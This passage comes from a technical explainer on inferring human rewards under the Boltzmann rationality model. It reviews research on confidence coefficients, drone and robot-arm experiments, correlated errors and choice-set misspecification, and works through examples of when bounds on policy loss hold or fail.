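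Estimating separate coefficients can also make a bound fail more often. Suppose the person's true coefficient is 1 in both conditions. When the moves agree in one condition and split in the other, the learner with separate coefficients gives the favoured cost a probability of 0.955, although the majority is right only 88% of the time. Its 95% bound holds 93.8% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the learner with a shared coefficient.

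Dividing the trips further makes the learner even more confident. If every trip has its own coefficient, any three-to-one split gives the favoured cost a probability of 0.975. The learner can no longer use one trip to judge how reliable the person is on another, and its posterior is the same as if it had fixed β̂ at about 1.8. Estimating separate coefficients therefore requires either several choices per situation or a prior that links the situations.

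### Predicting where a person will walk

Confidence can also change from moment to moment. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, studied a drone that has to fly near a walking person. The drone already has a reward model for the person, such as one in which they take the shortest path to a known goal. It considers about ten values of β and updates their probabilities after each observed action:

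new probability of β ∝ P(observed action | position, β) × old probability of β.

Suppose the person leaves the shortest path to avoid a coffee spill that the drone doesn't know about. This detour is very unlikely under a high β, so the drone shifts probability to low values of β. It then predicts that the person will move more randomly and could be in a wider range of positions. Fisac and colleagues call β "model confidence" because a low value may reflect a gap in the drone's model rather than irrational behaviour.

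A single mistake can have a large effect on this update. For two actions whose values differ by 1, a mistake multiplies the odds of a β of 0.05 against a β of 10 by about 10,700. A good choice only halves those odds, so the person needs 14 good choices to undo one mistake. Between observations, the drone also moves its probabilities slightly back towards equality, so older actions count less and confidence recovers sooner.

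The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three environments and replayed them with a simulated drone. They compared a version of the drone that inferred β with two that fixed it at 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions performed similarly. When people walked around a spill, the version that inferred β generally kept further away from them than either fixed version and reached its own goal faster. When people headed for an unknown goal, all three kept similar distances, but inferring β saved several seconds.

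The drone with a fixed β of 0.05 came closer to people than the one that inferred β, which is surprising because a low β spreads out the predicted motion. This may be because a very spread-out prediction puts little probability on any one place. In the paper's running example, the drone flies over a square 3.66 metres wide and must stay out of a 0.3-metre square around the person. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in the larger square, the chance of them being within 0.15 metres of the drone along both axes would be about 0.7%, which is below the planner's 1% collision threshold, before adding a margin for the drone's tracking errors. Lowering β can therefore make a motion predictor less cautious, as it sometimes does for a performance bound.

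The 1% threshold concerns where the person will be. Researchers could test whether the predictions justify it by counting how often the person enters areas predicted to be safe enough. Fisac and colleagues instead measured the drone's travel time and its smallest distance from the person. Their planner approximates the collision probability for a whole flight as the highest probability at any single moment. They acknowledge this is optimistic, but expect frequent replanning to reduce the risk.

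Perfect coverage of a person's motion would not ensure correct coverage for a bound on policy loss. The drone uses the person's reward only to predict where they will walk, while pursuing its own goal. A learner acting on the person's behalf must also determine how much the person would lose if it acted differently, and many rewards that predict the same walk can imply different losses.

Later work applies the same kind of update to other settings. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) uses it to predict how other vehicles will accelerate. In that paper, β has the opposite meaning, since an infinite value makes every acceleration equally likely regardless of the prediction model. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) speeds up the inference with specialised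 hardware.

### How much to learn from a single push

In reward learning, low confidence can make the learner change its reward estimate less. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, applied this idea to a robot arm that learns from a person's pushes. Suppose the person wants the arm to hold a cup upright, but the robot's reward model includes only the cup's distance from the table. Turning the cup may also move it closer to the table, so an ordinary learner would conclude that the person cares about that distance.

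To detect such cases, the robot asks whether a gentler push could have changed its known features by the same amount. If so, the person was probably trying to do something else. The estimate of confidence is

β̂ = k / (2 × (E − E_min)),

where E is the squared size of the push, E_min is the squared size of the gentlest push that has the same effect on the known features, and k is the number of dimensions of the push. For a seven-jointed arm k is 7. If E is 10 and E_min is 9, β̂ is 3.5. If E_min is only 2, most of the effort had no effect on those features, and β̂ falls to 0.44.

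This formula doesn't need the reward weights, because all the pushes it compares have the same effect on the known features. It therefore doesn't have to separate β from the size of the reward, but it does assume that people avoid unnecessary effort.

The robot next converts β̂ into a probability p that its features can explain the push. To calibrate this step, the researchers told people which feature to correct and recorded the β̂ of each push. The robot then updates its weights, which represent costs, as follows:

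new weights = old weights − step size × p × (features after the push − features before).

This is the usual update if p is 1, and the push leaves the weights unchanged if p is 0. Because p also depends on the new weights, the robot solves the equation numerically.

In recordings of pushes by 12 people, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). A study with 12 participants then compared the new update with the usual one on four tasks. The new update had significantly lower regret when the robot lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, regret did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991), though a study this small can't show that the two updates are equally good.

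Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because ignoring a misleading push keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it about the missing feature.

The method keeps only one set of weights, so it can't be used directly to compute a Value-at-Risk bound. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to full demonstrations and keeps a posterior over both β and the reward. This posterior covers 19 weight vectors with the same norm and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

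Twelve people demonstrated how to move a cup while keeping it away from a laptop. With a single good demonstration, the most probable β was about 100. When the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations with one shared β, the most probable value fell to about 1, because two people had moved too close to the laptop. As with the trips in the dark, a few poor choices lowered the learner's confidence in everyone. The learner still identified the right weights, because the other demonstrations agreed.

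In another test, people kept the cup away from their bodies, a preference the reward model didn't include. The posterior was nearly uniform over the weights and favoured the lowest values of β. A bound computed from it would reflect almost none of what the person demonstrated.

The method failed when a known feature could stand in for the missing one. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the learner became highly confident that these people cared about the laptop. A high β therefore shows that some candidate reward explains the behaviour well, though that reward may be the wrong one.

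### When the same mistake repeats

Each method so far treats a person's choices as independent given β and the reward, which exaggerates the evidence from habits. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by a longer route four days in a row. Given the person's reward, a Boltzmann model still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day, because past choices don't affect its predictions.

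Their alternative assumes that the person chooses a whole policy rather than each action or trip separately:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected return of the policy).

A person who has chosen a slightly bad policy will repeat the same mistakes. After the person takes the longer route a few times, the model assigns more probability to policies that take it, without having to change its estimate of the reward.

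The person who always crosses the rug out of habit, despite a penalty of 4, shows how this affects reward inference. After ten trips, the learner with a β̂ of 1 all but ruled out the true penalty because it treated the trips as independent choices. If it instead models the person as choosing once between always crossing and always walking around, based on the return from one trip, the ten trips count as one choice and the true penalty keeps a probability of 0.27. The robot still crosses the rug and loses 1, but its 95% bound holds because it is now 1 rather than 0.

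This protection depends on how many trips the expected return covers. If the person chose a policy based on the total return from all ten trips, the two policies would differ by 10 instead of 1, and a learner using the same β would again all but rule out the true cost. Correlated errors therefore reduce the weight of repeated behaviour only if β suits the period over which the learner adds up the rewards.

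Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model's predictions in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The reward was known. Across three kitchen layouts, the usual Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The new model adapted to each person during a game of less than three minutes and did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people playing.

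In tests with a simulated human partner, a robot trained with the new model also scored better than one trained with the Boltzmann model. Giving the robot a memory of its partner's actions made little difference, perhaps because policies with memory are hard to train, so the better scores don't show that adapting to a partner's habits during the game helped.

Earlier results show that a learner with the wrong model of behaviour can sometimes recover the best policies or even rank all policies correctly. It is therefore too strong in general to claim, as Laidlaw and Dragan do, that the correct reward can't be inferred from behaviour alone if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known. But poor predictions under a known reward are a good reason to distrust the width of a posterior. Laidlaw and Dragan leave using their own model to infer rewards to future work.

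### Separating carelessness from indifference

Letting β vary freely between states makes it harder to identify the reward. If someone often takes the worse option in one state, they may be careless there or may see little difference between the options. Their behaviour in other states helps distinguish these explanations when β is shared, but may not when each state has its own β.

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes a model in which each state's β is a weighted sum of its features. The state's cost is another weighted sum of the same features, and a path has probability proportional to

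exp(−sum over its states of β(state) × cost(state)).

Because β and cost appear only as a product, swapping their two sets of weights leaves every probability unchanged. In one simulated example, a person with cost weights of 0 and 1 and reliability weights of 1 and 100 would behave identically to someone with the two sets reversed. The learner therefore can't determine from one person's demonstrations which set describes what they want and which describes where they are careful.

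Lerner proposes learning from several people who share the same reward but differ in where they are reliable. This is reasonable when everyone has the same task, but adding more people doesn't help if they all find the same states difficult. Lerner reports recovering the weights in a simple simulated grid, but did not complete the planned experiments with human data.

Fixing the reward's scale doesn't solve the problem either. In the earlier example, an apple is worth 0.8 to the person and a pear 0.2. If the learner knows that the two values are positive and sum to 1, and assumes a shared β, the person's choices between each fruit and nothing eventually reveal both values. If the learner allows different coefficients for apple offers and pear offers, it can't recover the values, because a person who values both fruits at 0.5, with coefficients of 1.6 for apples and 0.4 for pears, would make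 each choice with the same probability.

The prior then determines how much uncertainty remains. Suppose each coefficient lies between 0.2 and 5, with equal prior probability for every doubling, and every division of the total value between the fruits is equally likely at first. After unlimited choices, the apple's value is still equally likely to be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.96. Three pears have a higher expected value than one apple, so the learner chooses the pears and loses 0.2. This loss is within the learner's 95% bound of 0.68, but more demonstrations of the same kind will neither tighten the bound nor correct the choice.

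### What low confidence means for the bound

None of these papers measured how often a bound on policy loss holds. When a learner discounts behaviour it can't explain, its posterior moves back towards the prior, which usually raises the bound. The higher bound protects the person only if the prior includes a reward under which the robot's policy loses as much as it really does.

The trips in the dark show how this can fail. Suppose the person crosses the rug at night because footsteps on the bare floor wake someone downstairs. The rug carries a penalty of 4, but at night each bare cell carries a penalty of 2 instead of 1. Crossing the rug then has a return of 6 and walking around has a return of 4, so a robot that walks around at night loses 2. Under a reward model that leaves out the footstep noise, the loss can be at most 1, so even the highest possible bound is too low.

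The learner might also have calibrated a low coefficient for the dark, perhaps because people often stumbled in it. If the person moves down twice in the light and right twice in the dark, this learner treats the moves in the dark as mistakes. With coefficients of 5 for the light and 1 for the dark, it assigns a probability of 0.9997 to a rug cost of 4, walks around the rug at night, and computes a bound of 0. Its posterior happens to favour the right rug cost, but its policy is wrong.

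Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from an error in the Boltzmann model. A third possibility is that the person never considered the option that the robot thinks they rejected. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both packets may infer that they like flashy packaging.

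The effect on the posterior depends on how the robot's list of options differs from the person's. In simulations where both lists included the best option, the posterior tended to be overconfident when the robot's list left out some of the person's options and underconfident when it added extra ones. An underconfident posterior could still lead to a bad policy. In one grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, so they took one through lava. The robot assumed they could have chosen a path that avoided the lava. Its posterior was less certain than the correct one, but its estimate of the reward was very wrong and led to a worse policy.

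Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone could stop and ask for clarification when every candidate reward has a low β. In the dark room, asking why the person crosses the rug could show whether they do it out of habit or out of concern for someone sleeping downstairs. Watching more trips might not, because the person would make the same moves in either case.
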